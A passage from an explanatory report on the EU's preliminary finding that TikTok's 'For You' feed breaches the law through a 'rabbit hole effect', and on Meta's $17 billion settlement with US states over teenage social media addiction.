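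On 6 November, the European Commission announced a further preliminary finding that TikTok's recommendation system breaks the Act because of a "rabbit hole effect" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*; Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). This finding concerns the ranking itself, so if the Commission upholds it, TikTok may have to change what its feed rewards as well as how people scroll through it.

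These findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission decides. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have made a final decision or imposed a fine in any of the three cases. It will have to show that the design creates the risk. The experiments on ranking suggest that this will be easier to show for what people see and how long they stay than for their general well-being.

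In the United States, pressure has come from the courts. On 26 August 2026, state attorneys general announced that Meta would pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The agreement settles claims by 47 states and ends a trial in Oakland, California, over teenage social media addiction. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* puts the payment at "up to $17.1 billion", so the final amount may be lower.

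Meta settled, so the trial ended without a verdict on whether its design harmed children. Other platforms have no ruling to follow, but the size of the payment gives them a reason to look at their own feeds. The promised measures concern children, so adults may see little change in how Meta ranks posts for them. However, a narrow aim may be easier to achieve than a broad one. One platform at the 2024 workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between teenagers and strangers, but found it very hard to improve people's general well-being.
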